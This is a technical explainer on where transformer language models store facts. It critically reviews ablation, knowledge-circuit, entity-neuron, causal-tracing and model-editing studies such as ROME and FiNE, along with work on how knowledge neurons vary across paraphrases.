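The two largest effects come from components that promote capitals in general. The feed-forward layers' direct contribution barely depends on the country, but removing these layers lowers the right capital's probability by more than 95%. Someone who ran only that test might conclude that the layers store each country's capital.

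The experiment measures only direct contributions at the last token, so it doesn't test whether feed-forward layers add information to the subject's representation earlier. The division of labour also varies with model size. In Pythia-6.9b, some relation heads did favour the correct answer, because information about the subject had already moved to the relation's tokens.

### Why removing one component at a time misleads

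Suppose that three components contribute to the answer to "The capital of Ireland is". These logits are invented for illustration:

| Component | Dublin | Paris | Irish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 4 |

No component has "Dublin" as its top word, but "Dublin" has the highest total because all three promote it. If these are the only possible answers, removing components has the following effects:

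| Removed | Top answer | Probability of "Dublin" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Dublin | 84% |
| Subject heads | Paris | 27% |
| Relation heads | Dublin | 69% |
| Feed-forward layers | Dublin | 69% |
| Relation heads and feed-forward layers | Irish | 27% |

Removing the feed-forward layers and the relation heads together does as much damage as removing the subject heads. A researcher who removed only one component at a time would miss this, and would conclude that the feed-forward layers matter about a quarter as much as the subject heads (a fall of 15 points against 58) and that the relation heads matter no more than the feed-forward layers. The subject heads would produce "Irish" on their own, but the researcher might also conclude that they store "Dublin".

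When a component is removed from a real model, the remaining components can also change their behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of factual recall, found that removing one attention layer made another contribute more. Late feed-forward layers often lowered the probability of the leading answer, but did so less when the attention layers promoting that answer were removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of this compensation to individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Removal therefore tends to understate how much a component contributes in the intact model. Chughtai and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting only a component's direct contribution to the logits, so the other components received their usual inputs.

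Effects can also overlap if attention and feed-forward layers work in sequence. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) removed attention blocks, feed-forward blocks or both over windows of layers, and compared the effect on factual words with the effect on function words. The gap between the two effects was 9.9 for feed-forward layers, 7.1 for attention and 9.8 for both together. This could happen if feed-forward layers retrieve a fact and attention then extracts it, because breaking either step would spoil the answer and breaking both would do little further harm. The joint effect therefore can't be divided into a feed-forward share and an attention share.

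### Knowledge circuits

Another approach is to search for a small part of the network that can produce the answer without the rest. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, treated a model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the output. For each relation, they set the connections between nodes to zero one at a time. If the log probability of the answer fell by less than a small threshold, they deleted the connection permanently. They called the remaining graph a knowledge circuit.

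In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits kept less than 10% of the graph. Yao and colleagues measured how often the right answer was among the top ten tokens, both for the facts they had used to build each circuit and for other facts with the same relation:

| Relation | Building facts, circuit | Other facts, full model | Other facts, circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital city | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Country's language | 100% | 16% | 75% |
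| Landmark's country | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Average of all 14 relations | 73% | 44% | 47% |

The full model averaged 98% on the building facts, so the circuits kept about three quarters of that performance. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the other facts.

It is odd that the circuit, which is only part of the model, gets a country's language right far more often than the full model does. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit leaves out components that add noise. Alternatively, the circuit may promote common languages regardless of the country, and a top-ten criterion would count many of those as correct. Giving the circuit the wrong country would help distinguish these explanations. For capitals, the test on other facts is uninformative because the full model also scored zero.

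In their example, "The official language of France is", attention and feed-forward layers both contribute to the answer. One attention head in layer 14 reads from the relation and outputs words like "language". Another head in the same layer reads from "France", and its output includes "French". Both outputs feed into feed-forward layer 17, after which "French" ranks first at the last token. Layer 17 is important to the answer, but at least one attention head has supplied "French" before it.

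A circuit is also only one set of parts that can produce the answer, and there may be others. If the model has two routes to "French", the search for a circuit can delete one as long as the other still works.

### Neurons for entities

Dai and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons by keeping the fact the same and varying the wording. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) instead kept the entity the same and varied what the prompt asked about it, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", to look for "entity cells", feed-forward neurons that respond to one entity whatever the question. The title refers to the "grandmother cell" hypothesis in neuroscience, that a single neuron can represent a particular person.

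They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the entity's name, in standard deviations from its average on 399 generic prompts. Each neuron's score was

score = (mean activation across prompts)² / standard deviation across prompts

A neuron with a mean of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, but 20 if its standard deviation is 5. The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate for that entity. Yona and colleagues repeated this for 200 popular entities in seven models.

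The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. The score may favour early layers, because the words before the name have had little chance to influence the vector there, so activations vary less between prompts. But candidates in the models outside the Qwen family were generally deeper and more spread out, so such a bias can't fully explain the results.

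One test of whether the model needs a candidate neuron is to multiply its activation by a negative number. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 (66%) passed this kind of test, meaning that recall for their own entity fell substantially without a general breakdown in the model. This is harsher than switching the neuron off, which would only remove its output. Multiplying by −3 adds three times that output in the opposite direction, which could push the model away from Obama even if other neurons would normally be enough to identify him.

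The second test replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". Yona and colleagues set the vector at "X" to an average over entities and then activated one entity's neuron. They used the 109 questions the model had answered correctly with the real name, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the top five. Activating the right neuron produced a correct answer for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron and 1.8% for the average vector alone. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated because they chose the best activation strength for each entity, trying values up to 200 times the normal difference from the average.

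Other model families gave much weaker results. The last column below uses a slightly different criterion, based on the answer's probability, and allows up to five neurons per entity:

| Model | Passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Also passed the activation test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

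In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron ranked first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", another for both "FBI" and its full form, and another for "Paris" in several scripts. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons respond to the entity rather than its spelling. But in their published list, Madrid shares a neuron with Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activation there, so some of the neurons may respond to a word that several entities share.

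Even a perfect entity neuron would not store a fact. Suppose a neuron responds to "Ireland", and its output vector has the same direction whether the prompt asks for the capital, the currency or the official language. If activating it helps the model answer all three questions, it most likely identifies the subject as Ireland, and other weights connect Ireland with Dublin. A paraphrase test would not distinguish this neuron from one that stored only the capital. Silencing each neuron would, because only silencing the entity neuron would also make "euro" less likely.

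The output vector could instead contain several facts about Ireland, in a form that later attention heads can read. The activation test can't rule this out. Yona and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe the neurons as access points to facts distributed elsewhere in the network.

### What remains of the storage claim

Facts do not seem to be confined to one layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a minimal set of layers that a subject's vector must pass through before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent Merkel's vector directly from one layer to a later one and filled the layers in between with vectors for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

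In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked, typically longer and deeper, so a fact might still be recoverable after one layer is damaged. However, each layer in this experiment includes both attention and feed-forward blocks, and Hochman and colleagues note that a necessary layer might only convert the vector into a usable form. Their results are evidence against storage in a single layer but are consistent with storage spread across many feed-forward layers.

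The 88% fall in the attributes rate is consistent with that broader claim, but also with the possibility that early feed-forward layers mainly identify the subject. A mathematical example shows that recall can depend on a component that stores no facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a small transformer in which each subject's input vector already contains all its attributes, and the feed-forward block only selects the one that the prompt requests. Removing that block would destroy recall. The paper also constructs a version with no feed-forward block, in which attention selects the attribute.

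Trained language models are unlikely to keep all their facts in the input vectors, given how few related words Geva and colleagues found there. Early feed-forward layers are still the best candidates for supplying much of what a model recalls about a subject, with attention heads supplying some of it. To show that these feed-forward layers store a particular fact, an experiment would have to change their weights so that the model can no longer name Ireland's capital but can still identify Ireland and name its currency.

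## Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored

Most of the experiments so far change a model's activations while it processes a prompt. Model editing changes the weights, which seems to test the storage claim more directly. After causal tracing had pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, Meng and colleagues tried to replace single facts by rewriting one matrix in one of those layers. They argued that an edit that carried over to paraphrases without affecting other subjects would show a detailed understanding of how the layer stores facts. The edits worked well, but this is weak evidence about where the old facts were stored, because the method can write a new fact into a matrix that never held the old one.

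### How ROME changes a matrix

Suppose researchers want a model to complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Paris". ROME treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer (W_down, here just W) as a memory that maps keys to values, and changes it in three steps:

1. Choose a key. The researchers run the model on texts that end in "Ireland" and record the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject. They do this with 50 short random beginnings and average the results to get the key, k*.
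2. Find a value. Using gradient descent, they search for a vector v* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at "Ireland". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Ireland is a", so that it still treats Ireland as a country. No weights have changed yet.
3. Solve for a new matrix W' that maps k* to v* and otherwise changes the layer's outputs as little as possible.

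The solution to the third step is

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The symbols mean the following:

- Wk* is the layer's current output for Ireland, so v* − Wk* is the change the researchers want in that output.
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. It records which neurons tend to be active together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Multiplying k* by it steers the change away from patterns of activation that many other keys share.
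- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The numerator is a column times a row, which gives a matrix, and the denominator is a single number.

The formula follows from assuming that W is already the least-squares fit to the layer's existing keys and values. Changing W by a matrix D then adds ‖DK‖² to the squared error. Minimising this under the condition (W + D)k* = v* gives DC = λ(k*)ᵀ for some column λ, so D = λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Putting D back into the condition gives λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). Every row of D is a multiple of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, which is why the method has "rank-one" in its name.

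### A layer with two neurons

In a simple example, a layer has two neurons and two outputs. The first output pushes the model towards "Dublin" and the second towards "Paris". W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3). Ireland's key is (1, 0), so the layer's output for Ireland is (3, 0), which favours "Dublin".

The researchers want the output to be v* = (0, 3), a change of (−3, 3). If C is the identity matrix, the formula becomes

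W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(k*)ᵀ / (k*·k*)

Here k*·k* is 1, so the edit just adds (−3, 3) to the first column of W. The new rows are (0, 0) and (3, 3). The table shows the effect on Ireland and on two other subjects with invented keys:

| Subject | Key | Overlap with k* | Output before | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| River Liffey | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (2.4, 1.8) | (0, 4.2) |
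| France | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

The output for another key k changes by (v* − Wk*) × (k*·k) / (k*·k*), so the side effects are proportional to the overlap between the two keys. France's key has no overlap with Ireland's, so the output for France stays the same. The Liffey's key has an overlap of 0.8, so its output changes by 80% as much as Ireland's, which is enough to change it from Dublin to Paris. With a realistic C, the side effects are instead proportional to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk.

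Now suppose W contains only zeros, so the layer stores nothing. The formula gives a new matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), which again maps Ireland's key to (0, 3), so the edit succeeds just as well. The equation W'k* = v* has a solution for any W as long as k* isn't zero.

The third step therefore can't fail for lack of a stored fact, but it can damage the model if a very small denominator makes the update very large. Benz and colleagues triggered this in GPT-2 XL by editing "China is located on the continent of" to give "Antarctica". The update was about a thousand times outside its normal size range, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose fiftyfold.

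The second step can fail, because there may be no v* that produces the new answer. One exists only if the later layers can carry information from the subject's position to the end of the prompt and turn it into a prediction. A successful edit is therefore good evidence for the influence claim that what this layer writes at "Ireland" can determine the answer. It doesn't show that the layer was writing "Dublin" there before the edit.

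### ROME's scores

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, which pairs each fact with a false replacement object. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the false object than to the true one. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts. The neighbour score uses prompts about other subjects with the same true object, and is the share for which that object is still more likely than the false one.

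| | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

No other method they tested did well on all three. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-2 XL also reached 100% efficacy, but its neighbour score fell to 40.4%. Dai and colleagues' method of editing through knowledge neurons reached only 28.7% efficacy.

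These scores compare only two objects, so the false object may not have been the model's top answer. The percentages also make the edit look stronger on paraphrases than it was. In GPT-2 XL, the false object's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the true object's for the edited prompt, and 62.7 points higher for paraphrases.

The paraphrase score shows that a change to one matrix affects other wordings, but this would happen even if the original fact was in a different layer. CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name unchanged, and ROME builds its key from that name with varied text in front. A paraphrase will therefore produce a key close to k*, and the edited matrix will return something close to v*. Likewise, neighbouring subjects have different names and mostly different keys, so the edit affects them less. The scores do show that a subject's key is fairly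 stable across wordings and distinct from the keys of similar subjects, which makes the layer a convenient place to write facts about a subject.

Other questions about the same subject are a harder test, because the key for Ireland is much the same whether the prompt asks about its capital or its currency. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three models in *Precise Localization of Memories*. After a ROME edit, GPT-J kept its answers to other questions about the subject only 37.4% of the time, compared with 49.1% for LLaMA-2-7B and 41.9% for LLaMA-3-8B. In one example, after they changed the American actress Jean Smart's occupation from voice actor to cello teacher in LLaMA-2, the model also said she was born in the Czech Republic.

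One would expect this if the layer supplied many facts about Jean Smart and ROME overwrote them together, but also if the layer supplied none of them and v* drowned out information from elsewhere. Either way, ROME usually doesn't isolate a single fact.

Benz and colleagues give an example of a fact written by ROME behaving differently from one learned in training. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token probabilities after each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, "Cape", probably from Cape Town, entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already in first place at layer 24. They argue that a genuine update of the stored fact should surface at about the same depth as the original. This is a single case, and a simpler explanation for part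 of the gap is that ROME optimises v* to make the new answer very likely, so "Germany" may appear early because the signal is unusually strong.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL and found that it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. Generalisation to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to the peak of the feed-forward effect in causal tracing. This is better evidence of where facts are stored than a successful edit at one layer, but both results are averages over many facts. If tracing finds where each fact is stored, and editing works best where the fact is stored, the two should also agree for individual facts.

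Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the feed-forward layers and ROME at nine layers, including its default, layer 6. They measured tracing by the fraction of the lost probability that restoring five neighbouring layers brought back. For editing, they used

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

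where P is the probability of the false object. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

If the two agreed, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 would be easier to edit there. The correlation was in fact slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked. (MEMIT uses the same approach as ROME but spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once.)

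Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the share explained only to 94.8%.

These figures are less decisive than they look because there was little variation to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last. No attention block follows the last layer, so an edit's effect at the subject can't reach a later token where the model answers. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between this layer and all the others.

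The paraphrase scores in the appendix are more informative because they varied more. Layer choice explained 27.9% of their variation and tracing explained 0.1%. Together they explained 30.3%, so tracing still added only 2.4 points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing feed-forward outputs. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where precise localisation should help most.

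### Other kinds of edit

Inserting a false answer may simply be the wrong task. Knowing where "Dublin" is stored might matter more for erasing it than for adding "Paris". Hase and colleagues therefore compared the usual task, which they call error injection, with four alternatives. They used ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column shows the most that tracing added to the explained variation with any of these methods:

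| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection | Make a false object more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true object less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true object more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the true object more likely when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

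Fact forcing, the task most like causal tracing, came closest to showing a link between tracing results and edit success. In both, the input is the same noisy prompt and the goal is to restore the same answer. Tracing added 3.2 points when five layers were fine-tuned, but only 0.3 with ROME. Even for fact forcing, choosing one good layer for all facts worked better than choosing layers by their tracing results.

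The erasure result is the hardest to reconcile with the storage claim. If some layers hold a fact and others don't, removal should work best in the layers that hold it. But an edit can lower the probability of "Dublin" without removing anything, by adding a signal against that answer to the residual stream. Many layers can do that, so erasure in this sense has the same problem as insertion.

### What the mismatch means for tracing

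Hase and colleagues suggest that localisation and editing answer different questions. Researchers use causal tracing to find where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, but to edit the fact they need to know where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. To explain the mismatch, Hase and colleagues hypothesise that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. An edit to one layer can then override what the others contribute.

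Suppose that layer 17 adds "Dublin" to the vector for Ireland. An edit at layer 6 could write "Paris" so strongly that the model answers "Paris" even though layer 17 still adds "Dublin". Tracing would have correctly identified layer 17 as important for recall, and the edit at layer 6 would still have worked. For this reason, Hase and colleagues don't reject tracing, which they think has provided real insight into the role of feed-forward layers at the last subject token, where ROME also works best on average.

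If this defence of tracing is right and editing and tracing test different things, then a successful edit isn't evidence for tracing, just as a poor match between the two isn't evidence against it. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If that is true, ROME should work in layers that don't hold the fact, so a successful edit wouldn't show where the fact is stored.

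Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, and read the results as evidence of storage. *Moir* (2026), a paper on a new editing method, traces six models and edits the seven consecutive layers with the largest total indirect effect. It interprets one tracing result as a sign of "highly localized factual storage", but cautions that these weights don't store facts in isolation.

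### Equally good edits at random locations

A natural control is to apply the same edit at a different location in the model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that this control can mislead unless the edit at each location is as good as possible. They studied whether the model Alpaca-7B gives true answers to questions that people often get wrong.

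They began with an existing method that trains a classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds a fixed vector to their outputs, in the direction that separates true from false answers. This made the model more truthful, while editing 16 random heads the same way often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take that as strong evidence that the selected heads represent truthfulness.

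However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors, so if the classifier does poorly on a head, the vector for that head will probably be poor too. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits directly. They used IPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one, here the true answer over a false answer to the same question. Each edit was a rank-one change to the matrix that combines a layer's heads, and it could act only through the chosen heads.

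With these better edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training without restrictions on heads, but in many cases 16 random heads did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the unrestricted training, though none of the five had a high classifier accuracy. The apparent advantage of the selected heads had come from the quality of the edits, although these heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

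Each edit acted only through the chosen heads, but its strength at any moment depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit through a random head could therefore use information that other heads had gathered. This makes the result for single heads less surprising, but it doesn't make the original inference valid, because a successful edit at the selected heads could also use information from other heads.

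The figures don't carry over to fact triples. Truthfulness is a general tendency, so one change in the right direction can improve many answers at once. Replacing Ireland's capital means changing one answer while leaving nearly everything else alone, and fewer locations may allow that. In addition, Wang and Veitch edited attention heads, not feed-forward layers. The same standard of evidence still applies to fact triples. An edit supports a location only if an equally well-optimised edit elsewhere does worse, but for facts in GPT-J, ROME exceeded 96% at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried.

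### Closer agreement in a diffusion model

Park and Jo found a much stronger relationship between tracing and editing in one model. They studied masked diffusion models, which start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each position. Of their two main models, LLaDA was trained from scratch and Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5.

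Researchers moved a window of four layers through LLaDA and Dream, edited facts in each window with an adapted version of MEMIT, and measured how often the model gave the new answer. They compared these rates with the average tracing effects for the same windows. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the windows in the same order, was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

Unreliable tracing doesn't seem to explain the low figure for Dream. Two other localisation methods, one based on gradients and one on zeroing feed-forward outputs, each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream. Editing, however, kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already declined.

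The 0.98 correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues either. They asked whether the facts with the strongest tracing effects at a given layer were the easiest to edit there. Park and Jo asked whether the layers with the strongest average effects were the best for editing on average, which is closer to Meng and colleagues' original comparison. Both measures could vary with depth regardless of where any particular fact is stored. Late in the network, attention has few layers left to carry information away from the subject, so restoring the subject's state and editing it should both become less effective. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, so the correlation is based on fewer independent comparisons than there are windows.

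The best token to edit can also differ from the token with the strongest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token. Park and Jo conclude that tracing gives evidence about where recall happens but doesn't determine the best place to edit. They chose their own editing layers by trying different ones.

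### Choosing neurons instead of layers

One response to these results is that causal tracing is too coarse, and that editing would depend on location if researchers located facts more precisely. Pan and colleagues make this case with a method called FiNE, which scores each neuron at the last token of the prompt by multiplying its activation by how strongly its output vector promotes the old answer. They select the five highest-scoring neurons for each token of that answer, excluding the last three layers, and train a change to their output vectors until the model gives the new answer.

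To test whether the selection mattered, they repeated the edits with random neurons. The last column shows how often the model's answers to other questions about the subject stayed the same:

| Model | Neurons | Edit succeeded | Also with another name for the subject | Other answers unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | Selected | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-J | Random | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
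| LLaMA-2-7B | Selected | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Random | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Selected | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Random | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

Editing random neurons produced the new answer almost as often as editing the selected ones in the two LLaMA models, and it worked for most facts in GPT-J. Success on the edited prompt therefore doesn't show that the edited neurons store the fact. Selecting neurons made a clearer difference when the question used another name for the subject, with gains of 11 to 30 points. Its effect on side effects was mixed. On a second measure of side effects, which checks whether the model keeps the original objects in relations that allow several, random neurons did better in two of the three models.

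ROME's performance suffered even less without its localisation step. Its success rate fell by only two to three points, and its edits changed other answers about the subject less often than they did with the step, but the edited models' text became more repetitive.

The gain on prompts that use other names for the subject is the best evidence in this group that location matters for an edit. But as with knowledge neurons, the selected neurons may promote the answer word without storing the fact. When the fact was that the actress Pooja Hegde is an Indian citizen, the top neurons in GPT-J promoted words such as "Delhi" and "Mumbai", and those in LLaMA-2 promoted "India" and "Indian". Changing the output of such neurons could change the answer whichever name the prompt uses for Hegde.

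It would help to ask the edited model about the citizenship of other Indian actors, because those answers should also change if the edit had changed neurons for "India" in general. Pan and colleagues' tests for side effects could hardly detect this, because at most 0.9% of the prompts in any of their three datasets changed the subject. CounterFact's neighbour prompts have the opposite gap, because they change the subject but keep the relation. ROME, which selects by subject, therefore did well on a test that changes the subject, and FiNE, which selects by answer, did well on one that keeps the subject.

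The two methods also succeed in different places. ROME edits layer 5 of LLaMA-2 by default, at the subject, while FiNE mostly selects neurons in the upper layers, using their activations at the end of the prompt. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to a single layer of LLaMA-2, it succeeded at least 99% of the time at each of the five layers they tried, from layer 5 to layer 25.

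## Does the location stay the same when the prompt is reworded?

The storage claim implies that a method will find the same neurons whether the prompt is "The capital of Ireland is" or "Ireland's capital is", but the influence claim does not. Several studies have therefore reworded prompts about the same fact and compared the locations. The locations often differ, but many things other than where the fact is stored can cause this.

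### How many neurons the wordings share

The main test comes from Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, who also wrote *The Knowledge Microscope*. They used 27,610 facts from ParaRel and three models. Dai and colleagues had kept only neurons that scored highly on most paraphrases of a fact, but Chen and colleagues located neurons for each wording separately, using Dai and colleagues' attribution scores and two later variants. They then calculated

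consistency score = neurons selected for more than one wording / neurons selected for any wording

If three wordings select neurons {A, B, C}, {B, C, D} and {C, E, F}, the score is 2/6, because only B and C appear more than once. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. The last column below combines their averages for consistent and inconsistent facts:

| Model | Facts that all three methods class as inconsistent | Average score with Dai and colleagues' method |
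| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55% | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 77% | 0.05 |

Changing one word in a prompt can change which neurons activate. In GPT-2, "has the position of" and "holds the position of" activated similar neurons for Suleiman I, a shah, but different neurons for Christoph Ahlhaus, a mayor.

These scores are low, but when there are many wordings, the score can be low even if all of them share some neurons. Suppose nine wordings all select the same four neurons, and each also selects six that no other wording does. The score is 4/(4 + 54), or 0.07, so the fact counts as inconsistent. But Dai and colleagues' filter would keep exactly those four neurons, about as many as it kept for an average fact.

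Cut-offs can also exaggerate small differences. If a method keeps neurons that score at least 2, a neuron that scores 2.1 on one wording and 1.9 on the next will be kept for the first and dropped for the second. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes this problem in searches for circuits, where importance scores vary from input to input and small fluctuations lead to different circuits in the final selection.

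Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in score between consistent and inconsistent facts. This difference adds no evidence, because they had used that score to sort the facts into the two groups.

### Erasing the neurons for one wording

Their editing experiments are more informative, because they test whether the neurons for one wording matter for the others. Chen and colleagues erased neurons by setting their weights to zero. For the inconsistent facts, they compared three sets: the neurons for one wording, the neurons for all wordings combined, and "stable" neurons, chosen for a high average score across wordings and little variation. The first three columns of results are scores from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

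| Model | Neurons erased | Erasure, original wording | Erasure, other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | One wording | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 6% |
| GPT-2 | All wordings | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 202% |
| GPT-2 | Stable | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 10% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One wording | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | All wordings | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 150% |
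| LLaMA-2-7B | Stable | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | One wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | All wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Stable | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons found with one wording had little effect on the other wordings. The effect carried over much better for consistent facts, with scores of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.30 in the three models. The consistency score therefore predicts how well erasure carries over between wordings, so it isn't only a product of cut-offs.

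An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They raised or lowered the activations of selected neurons and measured the change in the answer's probability. For inconsistent facts, the neurons identified with a given wording had a clear effect on the answer to that wording, while those identified with its paraphrases had much less. Neurons shared by all the other wordings had the smallest effect, although there may have been few or no such neurons for these facts.

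From these results, Chen and colleagues propose "query localisation", the view that for many facts the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. They see the success of the stable neurons as further support, because the method that selects them takes consistency into account. I would expect that method to do poorly if each wording had its own neurons, since there would be few stable ones to find.

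Erasing the stable neurons in LLaMA-3 scored 0.30 on other wordings, the same as for consistent facts, and did little damage elsewhere. Each wording probably uses some neurons of its own and some it shares with other wordings.

None of the three sets comes close to removing the fact from the LLaMA models. Even on the original wording, their erasure scores are at most 0.44, so much of what produces the answer must lie outside the selected neurons.

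### Whether attention selects the neurons

The second half of the proposal is that attention selects which neurons respond to a query. To test this, Chen and colleagues found the prompt positions that a given head attends to strongly, and suppressed or strengthened that attention. This considerably changed the activations of the query's own knowledge neurons. The activations of neurons for other wordings and of randomly chosen neurons changed much less.

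Some effect of this kind is inevitable, because feed-forward layers rely on attention for information from other positions. The effect's specificity is more interesting, but random neurons are as weak a control here as they were in Dai and colleagues' editing experiment.

Strengthening attention had less effect on the answer than suppressing it. This shows only that more attention doesn't help much when the model already has enough. Chen and colleagues take it as proof that attention selects facts and doesn't store them, but Geva and colleagues analyzed attention weights and found heads that do link subjects to answers.

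### A study that relies on stable neurons

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) assumes the opposite, that a fact has the same knowledge neurons in every context, and calls this assumption a cornerstone of its experiments. The study concerns two-step questions such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?". The researchers used simple questions to locate the neurons for each of the two facts, then used their average activation to judge whether the model recalled the facts while answering the two-step question.

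Activation was 8% to 13% lower on two-step questions in the three models tested. The researchers concluded that the models often fail to recall the facts, and that 28% to 44% of correct answers came from shortcuts that skip at least one of them. They also found higher activation when the models reasoned step by step, and inferred that this improves recall. All of these conclusions assume that a model uses the same neurons to recall a fact when the question changes. If a two-step question uses partly different neurons, activation in the original ones can fall even when the model recalls both facts.

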